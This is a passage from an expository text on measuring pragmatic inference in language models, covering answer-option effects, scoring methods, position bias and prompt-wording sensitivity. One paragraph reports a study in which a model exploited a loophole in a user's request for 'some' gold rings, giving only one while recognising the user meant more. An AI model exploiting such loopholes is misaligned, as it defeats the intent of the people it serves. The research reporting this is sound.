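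Degen and Goodman ran this calculation with the second group's ratings and found that a starting probability between 0.22 and 0.66 would explain the third group's answers. In a small pilot study, people who hadn't seen the sentence gave the full box a probability between 0.04 and 0.24, so the two ranges only just overlap. The third experiment had about a dozen people per version of the story, too few to detect a small effect. The explanation is plausible but needs a larger test, preferably with a story in which finding everything is likely from the start.

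Most of the items in the MIT battery resemble the third group's task, since the reader gets an utterance and chooses what the speaker meant. If changing the story doesn't change a model's choices, a researcher can't conclude that the model ignores context, because the same model might respond to the change if asked whether the remark was a natural thing to say.

### Two, three, four or five options

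Changing only the number of options can have a similar effect. Jasbi and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed them cards with one or two animals on them. A blindfolded cartoon character called Bob guessed what was on each card, and participants judged his guesses. Bob was blindfolded because "a cat or a dog" is an odd thing to say if you can see the card.

All participants saw the same 24 trials, but one group could answer only "wrong" or "right". A second group could also answer "neither", a third had "kinda wrong" and "kinda right" instead of "neither", and a fourth had all five options. Bob's critical guesses were true but not fully informative. When the card showed a cat and a dog, he might say "There is a cat or a dog", which people often take to mean "not both", or "There is a cat", which they may take to mean "only a cat".

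With two options, the traditional linking function counts each "wrong" answer as an implicature. When there are intermediate options, the researcher has to decide how to classify those answers. Jasbi and colleagues compare two rules for doing so.

- Under the strong rule, only "wrong" counts as an implicature. Somebody who really understood "not both" should think the sentence false.
- Under the weak rule, every answer except "right" counts. A true but unhelpful sentence belongs somewhere in the middle, so a middling answer shows that the participant noticed the problem.

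If a third of participants said "wrong", a third "neither" and a third "right", the strong rule would give an implicature rate of 1/3 and the weak rule 2/3. (The paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own definitions.) The choice of rule would therefore determine whether most people appear to draw the implicature.

The real results differed even more.

| Options | People | "A cat or a dog", strong rule | "A cat or a dog", weak rule | "A cat", strong rule | "A cat", weak rule |
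|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 38% | 38% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 53 | 23% | 34% | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 43 | 6% | 61% | 2% | 73% |
| 5 | 54 | 6% | 63% | 2% | 76% |

With five options, the rate for "or" is either 6% or 63%, depending on which answers are counted. Most of the difference comes from the 52% who chose "kinda right". Almost nobody chose "neither" when "kinda right" was available, so participants seem to have considered these guesses less than fully right rather than halfway between right and wrong. With only two options, many of them presumably chose "right", which made them look more literal than they were.

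Which sentence produces more implicatures also depends on the number of answer options. With two options, people objected to "a cat or a dog" more often than to "a cat". With four or five, "a cat" produces more implicatures under the weak rule.

Suppose a researcher gives a model five options, uses the weak rule, and compares the result with human norms from a two-option experiment. A model that answered exactly as people do would score 63%, compared with 38% in the human norms, and the researcher might report that it draws too many implicatures.

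### A more explicit linking function

The strong and weak rules are both guesses about what an answer means. Waldon and Degen, in *Modeling Behavior in Truth Value Judgment Task Experiments* (2020), tried to replace them with a calculation, using the same data. They suppose that participants estimate how likely a helpful speaker would be to say the sentence about the card, then answer "right" if that probability is above some threshold and "wrong" if it is below. Tasks with more answer options require more thresholds.

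In the simplest version, a speaker prefers sentences that narrow down the possible cards. There are six cards: three with one animal and three with two. "There is a cat and a dog" fits one card, "There is a cat" fits three, and "There is a cat or a dog" fits five. A listener who hears the sentence and picks a fitting card at random will therefore find the right one with probability 1, 1/3 or 1/5. If the speaker chooses among the true sentences in proportion to these numbers, and "There is a dog" is also available, the probabilities for a card with both animals are:

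- "a cat and a dog": 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/5) ≈ 0.54
- "a cat": 0.18
- "a dog": 0.18
- "a cat or a dog": 0.11

A threshold of about 0.15 would make "a cat" right and "a cat or a dog" wrong. This matches the two-option results, in which people objected more to "a cat or a dog" than to "a cat". But if adding answer options only adds thresholds, "a cat or a dog" should also get lower ratings when there are four or five options. Instead, people rated it "right" more often than "a cat".

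The model also fails to explain some responses to false sentences. When a card shows only a cat, a speaker in the model never says "There is a cat and a dog", because it is false, so everybody should call it "wrong". With four options, only 46% did, while 32% said "kinda wrong" and 19% said "kinda right". Waldon and Degen therefore add the assumption that speakers sometimes say things that are strictly false but partly useful. They report that the revised model accounts for the in-between answers and the half-acceptance of false sentences. They built the revision to explain these data, so it still needs to predict the results of a new experiment.

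The partly accepted false sentences also show a drawback of extra options. "There is a cat and a dog" is plainly false of a card with one cat, and people judged it false when they had only two options. In *How many response options in a TVJT?* (2021; a TVJT is a truth-value judgement task), Zhang, Ricciardi and Davidson suggest that the middle answers led people to grade the sentence in two halves, one true and one false. If so, the finer scale created a judgement that the researchers didn't want.

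For other sentences, the finer scale is informative because the disagreement persists. In one of Zhang and colleagues' stories, Julie thinks that a poem about the ocean will win a competition. Elizabeth wrote the poem, but Julie thinks Nicole did. People disagreed about the statement that Julie believes Elizabeth's poem is going to win. Given five options, they still split between the two ends of the scale, so they seem to disagree about whether the statement is true, rather than just finding it awkward. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary the number of options and draw conclusions from the comparison.

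### What it would cost to match the options

The simplest change would be to give every task four options. Researchers could delete one wrong answer from each metaphor and humour item, but the people who had chosen it would have to choose something else, so the old human scores would no longer apply exactly. The coherence task is harder to change because it has only two possible answers: the sentences belong together or they don't. A researcher could ask which of four sentences best continues a story, but that would be a different task, similar to the humour one. Adding options that nobody would choose only lowers the nominal chance level.

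Researchers could instead offer only the intended and the literal meaning. Every item would then have a chance level of 50% and would test whether the reader went beyond the words, which is what most people care about. The published PILAPS errors allow a rough preview. Counting only the English answers that were either correct or literal, the models chose the intended answer 87% of the time for both indirect speech and deceit, 78% for metaphor, 77% for humour, 75% for maxims and 67% for irony. Humour rises from last place to fourth, mainly because choices of its unrelated and associative endings no longer count as errors. A real two-way test might give other results, since the models that chose those endings would have to pick one of the two remaining options.

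This format loses the information from the distractors, such as the difference between GPT-2's guesses and Flan-T5 (base)'s literal answers. Hu and colleagues designed their study partly as a reply to earlier tests that recorded only whether a response was pragmatic. A model that always avoided the literal option would also get full marks, unless the researchers added some sincere remarks.

A two-way test also needs more items. To score significantly above chance at the 5% level on 20 questions, a model needs 15 right answers with two options, 9 with four and 8 with five.

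Sharing distractor types across tasks would keep the error data and make errors easier to compare. Every item could have one literal answer, one wrong inference and one associative answer as distractors. This solution would take the most work, because experts would have to rewrite most of the battery and psychologists would have to test it on people again. Some of the new options might not be convincing. It is easy to invent a wrong inference about why Jane praises the latte, but hard to do so for a missing punchline, where nobody has yet said anything to interpret. The researchers would also have to agree on the labels, and the case of the investors who enjoy picking nuts suggests that they might not.

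None of these changes would show how a model responds without a list of options. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) quotes the objection that a model may select the correct option and still "fail to respond pragmatically by itself". Open questions avoid this problem, but their answers are harder to score consistently. A model playing Nate might say "I'll take it with me", which shows that it caught the hint, or "Yes, back by six", which suggests that it didn't. Two judges could reasonably disagree about whether "Do you need anything?" shows that it caught the hint.

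## Reading an answer out of a model

A list of options limits what a model can answer, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as its choice, because a model produces probabilities for the next token instead of clicking on an option as a person does. Researchers can turn those probabilities into an answer in several ways, and each is a linking function, like the rules that classified "kinda right" as an implicature or a literal reading.

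Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, compared five methods on the stories that Hu and colleagues had used. The irony item about Stefan and Kim, who fight in the back of the car until their father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here", shows how they differ. It asks what the father wanted to convey and has four options:

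- He does not want to listen to his kids' arguments. (intended)
- He enjoys listening to his kids fighting. (literal)
- AC gives them some needed cool. (associative distractor)
- He remembers about his wife's birthday. (unrelated distractor)

### Free generation

In free generation, the prompt contains the instructions, the story and the question but no answer options, and the model generates its own answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues collected answers of up to 50 tokens and judged for themselves whether each one matched the intended option.

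"He is annoyed that the children are fighting" would clearly match. "He is being sarcastic" is harder to judge, because it identifies the irony without saying what the father wants. With this method the model gets no hints from the options, but the comparison with people is less fair, since they did see the options.

### Scoring the text of each option

String scoring uses the same prompt, but the model doesn't write anything. A program appends one option at a time and records how probable the model finds each token. For an option o with tokens w₁ to wₙ and a prompt I, the raw score is

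P(o | I) = P(w₁ | I) × P(w₂ | I, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | I, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long options tend to lose. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms:

average score = log P(o | I) / n

Averaging doesn't help with a second problem, which is that a good answer can score badly because there is a more common way to say it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't listed. The two answers compete for the same limited probability, so "Whirlpool bath" gets a lower score. The father's annoyance could similarly be put in dozens of ways, only one of which is an option.

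Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to ask how much the question raises an option's probability. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a version of this with a second prompt, I₀, which leaves out the story and the question:

corrected score = log P(o | I) − log P(o | I₀)

The numbers in this table are invented. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and the one closest to zero is the most probable.

| Option | Tokens | Raw (log) | Average | Without story and question (log) | Corrected |
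|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 12 | −27 | −2.25 | −36 | **+9** |
| Literal | 8 | **−16** | **−2.00** | −20 | +4 |
| Associative | 7 | −28 | −4.00 | −29 | +1 |
| Unrelated | 8 | −24 | −3.00 | −23 | −1 |

The literal option has the higher raw and average scores, but the intended option has the higher corrected score. In this example, the literal option is a more ordinary sentence and would be more probable than the intended one whatever the father had said. But adding the story and question makes the intended option about 8,100 times more probable (e⁹), and the literal one only 55 times (e⁴).

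The correction does not always help. Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model on more than a dozen datasets, and a different rule performed best on each of these three.

| Dataset | Raw | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | **73.5%** | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | **77.2%** | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | **58.0%** |

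The corrected score performed best on most of the datasets. A researcher who tried all three rules on HellaSwag and reported only the best could still raise the model's score by up to 24 points without changing the model.

### Labels, ratings and similarity

Label scoring, which Hu and colleagues used, shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of their numbers. The length and wording of the options no longer affect the score directly, because each answer is a single token. Listing the options also shows the model which answers are allowed. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), models put nearly all their probability on the listed answers once they had seen one example in this format. This didn't always make them more accurate. The model also has to match each number to the right text, an auxiliary task demand that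 string scoring avoids.

The rating method asks about one option at a time. The prompt contains the option and a five-point scale, for example from very implausible to very plausible, and the score is the average rating weighted by probability:

rating = 1 × P("1") + 2 × P("2") + 3 × P("3") + 4 × P("4") + 5 × P("5")

Suppose the model gives the five points probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 (also invented) for the intended reading of the father's remark. The rating is the weighted average, 4.15. If the probabilities for the literal reading are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, its rating is 3.60, so the intended reading rates higher. This method takes four prompts per irony item instead of one.

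The last method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. The program computes an embedding E(I) for the prompt and E(o) for each option, and picks the option with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity = E(I) · E(o) / (|E(I)| × |E(o)|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarities were, say, 0.81 for the intended option, 0.84 for the literal one, 0.74 for the air conditioning and 0.70 for the birthday, the model would choose the literal option and fail the item. Results like this are plausible because the literal option repeats the story's fighting and its pleasant mood, so similarity between texts is a poor guide to irony.

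### Five methods on the same seven tasks

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the five methods to all seven of Hu and colleagues' tasks. They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-002, Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, and Flan-T5 (XL). All four are now outdated, and OpenAI has withdrawn its two.

No method was best for all the models. Label scoring gave the highest accuracy for three of them. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did best with free generation and reached the highest accuracy of any combination of model and method. String scoring also beat label scoring for this model. The best method could vary by task even within a single model, as with text-davinci-002, for which free generation, string scoring and label scoring were each best on some tasks.

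Tsvilodub and colleagues concluded that label scoring was the best and most stable method overall. They advised against ratings, which cost more and brought no clear benefit. Embeddings also did worse in general. Ratings had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tried four scales and reported the best one for each model. String scores did not get this advantage in the task-by-task comparison, which averaged the results of five formulas. The embedding results are weak evidence about the two OpenAI models, since the embeddings came from a separate model.

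The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. LLaMA-2 did especially badly with free generation and string scoring, so a researcher using only those methods would have underestimated it.

How answers are scored can still reverse a conclusion. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used 2,000 items to test whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, made the small model SmolLM2-1.7B worse at choosing a correct answer over a made-up one. They compared a 4-bit version with a 16-bit version.

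| Scoring method | Change in accuracy after shrinking the model |
|---|---|
| String scoring, averaged over length | +9.8 points |
| String scoring, raw | +0.8 points |
| Label scoring, original order of options | −13.6 points |
| Label scoring, averaged over two orders | −7.3 points |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the second. Across eight small models and several datasets, the string and label estimates of the effect had a correlation of only 0.10, though measurement noise alone would have allowed about 0.77. The study didn't test pragmatics, but it shows that comparing two versions of one model with the same method can still mislead, because the change to the model can also change how well the method works.

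### Preferred labels and positions

The effect of option order in that table comes from a bias that label scoring is prone to. A model may give extra probability to a label such as "1" or "D", or to whichever option comes first or last, regardless of what the options say. Based on its experiments, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes most of this bias to the labels and a smaller, less regular part to position.

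Suppose, again with invented numbers, that based on content alone a model would give the intended reading of the father's remark a probability of 0.40, the literal reading 0.30, and the two distractors 0.15 each, but that it also gives the label "1" twice the weight of any other label. If the literal option comes first, its share doubles to 0.60. After rescaling so that the shares sum to 1, the literal option has 0.46 and the intended one 0.31, so the model gets the item wrong.

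The usual control is to shuffle the options. If the researcher rotates them so that each one comes first once, the model in the example picks the intended option in three of the four orders, which gives it 75% on this item if each order is scored separately. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders gives 0.39 for the intended option and 0.30 for the literal one, almost exactly the model's preferences based on content. The model then scores 100% on the item, so researchers should report which method they used.

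The five random orders that Hu and colleagues used can't place the intended answer equally often in each of four positions, but the imbalance should mostly even out over 20 to 40 items. Rotating the intended answer through all four positions avoids the imbalance. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can also estimate its bias toward each label and remove it, as the PriDe method does.

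Shuffling protects the average score but doesn't show which kind of bias a model has. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D too often, and its developers couldn't tell whether it preferred the letter or the last place. Asking each question three times with the option texts in different places and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a gain of four questions on a 50-question test. D was still last every time, so the vote couldn't separate the two explanations, and separating them would take a list whose labels are out of order.

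Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the size of this bias in newer models. They tested about 14,000 English exam questions with the correct answer to each placed at A, then B, C and D. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in points, between the best and the worst position.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, after five example questions | English, "Let's think step by step" | Chinese, "Let's think step by step" |
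|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but the trend is uneven. DeepSeek-V4 is more than twice the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 but had a larger gap when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 was steady in English but moved by more than 20 points in Chinese, so an unshuffled test could produce a false difference between the two languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position with its built-in reasoning switched on, and Li and colleagues describe models that use such reasoning as nearly immune.

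The worked examples in a prompt are a separate source of bias. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions out of random words and marked a random option as correct in each, so a model can only guess and should score 25%. But the models picked up the position of the correct answer from the examples. When that position was the same in five worked examples as in the test question, some models scored above 95%, and none of the 13 averaged below 40%.

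Nowak and colleagues then put the same dash before every option, asked the models to write out their full answer, and used embeddings to find the closest option. Several models' scores fell to nearly 25% on the nonsense questions, as they should, and on real tests the variance between option orders fell to about a third. Embeddings work better here than for picking an interpretation, because they only have to match an answer to the option it repeats or paraphrases.

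### Measuring probabilities or asking a question

All the methods so far ask the model what somebody meant. For some kinds of linguistic knowledge, researchers can skip the question and compare the probabilities of sentences, which is called direct probability measurement. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this with metalinguistic prompting, which asks the model to judge a sentence. To test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The metalinguistic version quotes the beginning of the sentence and asks which word is most likely to come next.

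Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, with three wordings of each question.

| Task | Material | Direct measurement | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 606 sentences, including 222 from fresh news articles | Probability of the real last word | "What word is most likely to come next?" |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which last word is more probable | Which of the two words is more likely |
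| Sentence judgement | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has studied" or "have studied" | Which sentence is more probable | Is this a good sentence of English? (one at a time) |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which of the two is better, 1 or 2? |

The direct method nearly always did best. Among the prompts, showing both sentences together worked better than asking about one at a time, at least for models that did better than chance. Direct and prompted results also agreed less as the task moved away from predicting a word. *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models’ linguistic generalizations*, an earlier version of the paper, gives correlations between them of 0.63 to 0.79 on word prediction, depending on the wording, and 0.20 to 0.24 on the two sentence tasks.

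Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt doesn't conclusively show that it lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against any such distinction. He reasoned that a model, unlike a tired or hurried person, wouldn't do better with more time, so its mistakes show gaps in its competence.

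These models are long out of date, and the gap has narrowed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) reports high accuracy with both methods on 21 open models. But a model's answers to prompts predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The answers therefore don't seem to be reports of the probabilities, even when both are right.

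Measuring probabilities directly may not have the same advantage for pragmatics as it does for grammar. Sentences in the training data are mostly grammatical, so a model's knowledge of grammar shows up in the probabilities it assigns. Few stories go on to explain that a character was being ironic, so a model may assign the intended reading a low probability as a continuation even if it would produce that reading when asked. In the scalar implicature experiments of *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the Qwen2 models scored very low by direct probability and sometimes near the maximum when prompted.

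*Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026), a student workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, reports a similar advantage for asking models directly. Kang gave people and four models 36 items with two interpretations each, covering sarcasm, "some", numbers and unusually roundabout wording. For two of the models, Kang recorded which interpretation had the lower surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. The other two models named their choice.

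| | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | Choosing an interpretation | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Response | 86.1% |
| Gemini-flash-1.5 | Response | 80.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | Surprisal | 55.6% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Surprisal | 44.4% |

The human figure seems to include three attention checks that all 20 people passed. Without them, the figure for the 36 test items would be about 91%.

Kang concludes that surprisal fails to capture human-like pragmatic behaviour, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the models. RoBERTa and GPT-Neo are small models from 2019 and 2021, while the other two are much newer and trained to follow instructions. The prompt also told the newer models what an implied meaning is.

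The surprisal results may also reflect a fixed preference for one interpretation. Most items come in pairs that share the same two interpretations. "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" is meant to suggest that she didn't paint it, and "Carolyn was able to paint the board" that she did. On these pairs, RoBERTa and GPT-Neo scored higher than people on the first kind of sentence and got every one of the second kind wrong. This would happen if the models assigned "she didn't" a higher probability whatever the speaker said. Subtracting each interpretation's probability without the utterance, as in the corrected string score, would remove such a preference. Running both methods on one open, instruction-tuned model would be a fairer test.

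### Models that hide their probabilities or reason first

Researchers often can't choose between these methods any more, because the companies that run the strongest models rarely release token probabilities. Shortly before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting researchers look up the probability of any token they chose in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 25 models with a questionnaire, and only seven of them provided token probabilities.

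Some researchers therefore score open models by probability and closed models by the text they write, as in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test. This is practical, but it has the same flaw as Kang's comparison, because a difference between an open and a closed model may come from the scoring. Having every model write its answer avoids this problem.

You can estimate a model's answer probabilities by asking it the same question many times. If it chooses the intended reading M times in K attempts, the estimated probability of that reading is M/K. Contreras asked each question 30 times, with the randomness setting (temperature) at 1. For the seven models that exposed their probabilities, the average ratings correlated at 0.999 with the probability-weighted ratings, so sampling was an excellent substitute for reading the probabilities directly in that study.

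Rare answers are harder to measure this way. If a reading never appears in 30 attempts, its true probability could still be almost 10%. If it never appears in ten, the number of attempts Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used for OpenAI's models, its probability could be as high as 26% (both figures are one-sided 95% limits). Some services show the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but an answer label may be missing from that list. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) recommends going back to M/K when the displayed probabilities don't match how often the model gives each answer.

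When a service doesn't return a model's probabilities, a researcher can't estimate the model's preference for certain option labels and remove it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, therefore treats reordering the options as the only remedy in such cases, and notes that telling a model the options are in random order does not remove the bias.

Label scoring reads the probabilities right after the prompt, so for a model that reasons before it answers, it measures how the model would answer without reasoning. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes an alternative that takes the reasoning into account. Each time the model answers question x, it first writes a line of reasoning r, and each r leads to its own probabilities for the options, P(a | r, x). The probability of an answer a is the average of P(a | r, x) over all the lines of reasoning the model might write, weighted by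 how likely it is to write each one.

In an invented case, the model detects in seven attempts out of ten that the children are fighting, and gives the intended reading of the father's remark a probability of 0.99. In the other three, it interprets the remark literally and gives the intended reading 0.02. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. A researcher who looked at only one attempt would see near-certainty for or against the intended reading. Researchers therefore need several attempts even when they can see the probabilities, although each attempt then gives more information than an answer alone.

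With an open model, a researcher can also follow a single line of reasoning as it develops. *STEP* (2026) adds a short request for the answer after each step and reads off the label probabilities, without generating more text, to predict whether the final answer will be right. On the irony item, this method could show whether a model starts with the literal reading and then drops it. However, the added request changes the prompt, and a model that has to answer partway through may favour an option it wouldn't otherwise have chosen at that point.

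## Prompt wording or competence

If a short request added to a prompt can change a model's answer, so can the wording of the question. A researcher who uses only one wording may be measuring that wording. Ye-eun Cho of Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul asks in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* whether models have pragmatic competence or "merely appear competent under specific evaluation conditions". The argument behind this worry has two premises:

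1. Equivalent wordings of a test give the same model different scores.
2. An ability does not change when a researcher swaps one wording for an equivalent one.

A score from a single prompt wording may not accurately measure a model's pragmatic ability. If a model scores 80% with one wording and 50% with another, at least one score misstates its ability, but the other could be accurate. The difference also doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

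### Do equivalent wordings change the score?

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) measured how prompt wording affects models' performance on a pragmatic task, using models that are now long out of date. The task has 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to her party, and he replies that he has to work. One copy of the exchange ends "which means no" and another ends "which means yes", and a model passes if it gives the first copy the higher probability. Probabilities were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to answer yes or no.

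The researchers put each exchange into six templates. Three were slightly different ordinary sentences, and three were structured, with labels such as "Question:", "response:" and "meaning:".

| Model, without worked examples | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over the six templates |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (2.7B) | 53.4% | 0.3 |
| T0 (11B) | 55.6% | 7.0 |
| Cohere-command (52B) | 60.2% | 5.2 |
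| ChatGPT | 72.1% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 1.8 |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that their results were robust to wording, because the group of models that included GPT-4 still did better than the other groups and worse than people, who averaged 86.2%. That is fair for the ranking of groups, but less so for the scores of single models. With six templates, a standard deviation of 7.0 means that the best and worst templates were at least 12 points apart. BlenderBot's scores varied little across templates, but they were only just above the 50% chance level, and a model that always answered "yes" would not vary at all.

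Some of the spread in scores came from the format. One worked example raised Cohere-command's accuracy from 60.2% to 72.8%, but the researchers doubted that a single example could teach a model to understand implicatures. They repeated the test with random answers attached to the examples, and accuracy didn't fall. The examples apparently showed the model how to answer, so the format had been an auxiliary task demand.

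In newer results, the effect of wording varies a lot. Cao and colleagues found that three wordings of their plain instructions made no overall difference to accuracy on PILAPS, although wording mattered more in prompts that asked for reasoning. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which reran human studies with models as participants, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 1.3 points across three wordings on one study and by 13.3 points on another.

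In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to hand them over when asked. A user then said, "give me some of your gold rings," a request that a model can exploit by giving away only one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials, yet when asked what the user wanted, it always answered "more than one".

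The researchers then changed "some of your" to "some" in one version and "user" to "friend" in another. Over 40 scenarios, the model gave away an average of 1.70 objects with the original wording, 1.73 with the first change and 1.78 with the second. The differences were not significant.

This is evidence against the first premise, but it covers only one model and edits of a word or two, and averages can hide changes in individual scenarios. People might well be more generous to a "friend" than to a "user", so a steady average could also mean that the model's answers did not reflect a relevant detail. In the same study, whether a request came from a boss or a subordinate had little effect on models, though it does affect people. The response format may matter more than single words. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave away several objects when they answered freely, but they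 sometimes chose the loophole in stories with multiple-choice answers. The stories were different, though, so the format may not be the reason.

The largest wording effects come from a different task, in which models grade texts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model write four paraphrases of each standard grading prompt and gave all the versions to five models. When a model graded the same texts repeatedly with one prompt, agreement was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to 0.24 by the paper's headline figure, or 0.40 by its average over grading tasks. When the judge checked answers to reading questions, rewording the prompt changed the rank positions of the four models being graded in 43% of comparisons, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one of the dialogue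 tasks, the ranking never changed.

So the first premise holds only for some models and tasks, and a researcher can't tell which without trying several wordings.

### What counts as an equivalent wording

The argument also assumes that the wordings are equivalent. Subasic and colleagues asked in one prompt "Is the response understandable?" and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a strict grader could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. People who compared the paraphrases rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for differences like this.

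In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using models as raters, Kishore (2026) sensibly treats a paraphrase that changes what the test measures, for example by adding a criterion, as a different test. Kishore recommends fixing the content first, varying only irrelevant features such as instruction order or output format, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before any data are collected. Otherwise, a researcher who has seen the scores could dismiss an inconvenient wording as "not really equivalent".

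Equivalence is especially hard to establish in pragmatic tests, because listeners draw conclusions from phrasing as well as literal content. A reader who took the hint in "What might she be trying to convey?" and looked for a non-literal answer would show some pragmatic skill, but that same sensitivity to wording might lower their score on a more neutral question.

The second premise is easier to accept for abilities than for scores. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities on attributes such as size, notes that a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. But a test score also depends on whether the model understood the question. A student's marks may drop when a teacher writes the sums in tiny print, even though the student's arithmetic is no worse. When two wordings produce different scores,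 the scores alone don't show whether the low-scoring wording is confusing or the high-scoring one gives the answer away.

### Cho's comparison of methods

Cho's study of scalar implicature is the most direct test of how much a pragmatic score depends on the method. The word pairs, such as "good" and "excellent", came from a human experiment. GPT-4o used them to write 6,000 items, each with a sentence such as "The movie is good" and two candidate interpretations, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The first, the scalar implicature, counts as correct.

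Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As in Hu and Levy's work on grammar, one method measured probabilities directly and three asked the model a question.

| Method | Judging one sentence | Comparing two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which interpretation is more probable after "The movie is good"? | The same measurement |
| Simple question | "Can you conclude from" the first sentence "that" the second? | Which sentence can you conclude, 1 or 2? |
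| Question with a role | The same, after "You are a helpful writing assistant" | The same, with that role |
| Complex question | The interpretation comes first, then the question | Both interpretations come first, then the question |

When models judged one sentence at a time, Cho asked about each interpretation separately and counted an item as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for "not excellent" than for "excellent". In the comparison, an item counted as correct if the model gave "1" a higher probability than "2".

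Prompting with questions produced higher accuracy than the direct method, except in a few cases with the smaller Flan-T5 models. The gap was widest for Qwen2. Models did better when they compared two interpretations than when they judged each one separately. No wording of the question was consistently best. The correlations between direct and prompted results were weak, ranging from −0.15 to 0.27, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

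Cho then looked for scalar diversity, which a model that resembles people should also show. Cho ordered the word pairs by how strongly they trigger the implicature, plotted accuracy in that order and calculated the slope. A slope near zero means that the model treated all pairs alike.

| Model | Direct | Judging: simple | Judging: role | Judging: complex | Comparing: simple | Comparing: role | Comparing: complex |
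|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.39 | −1.15 | −1.34 | −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −2.21 | −2.15 | −1.40 | −2.00 | −1.49 | −2.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −2.37 | −2.37 | −1.40 | −2.24 | −2.16 | −2.28 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −2.06 | −1.52 | −0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.58 | −1.46 | −1.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
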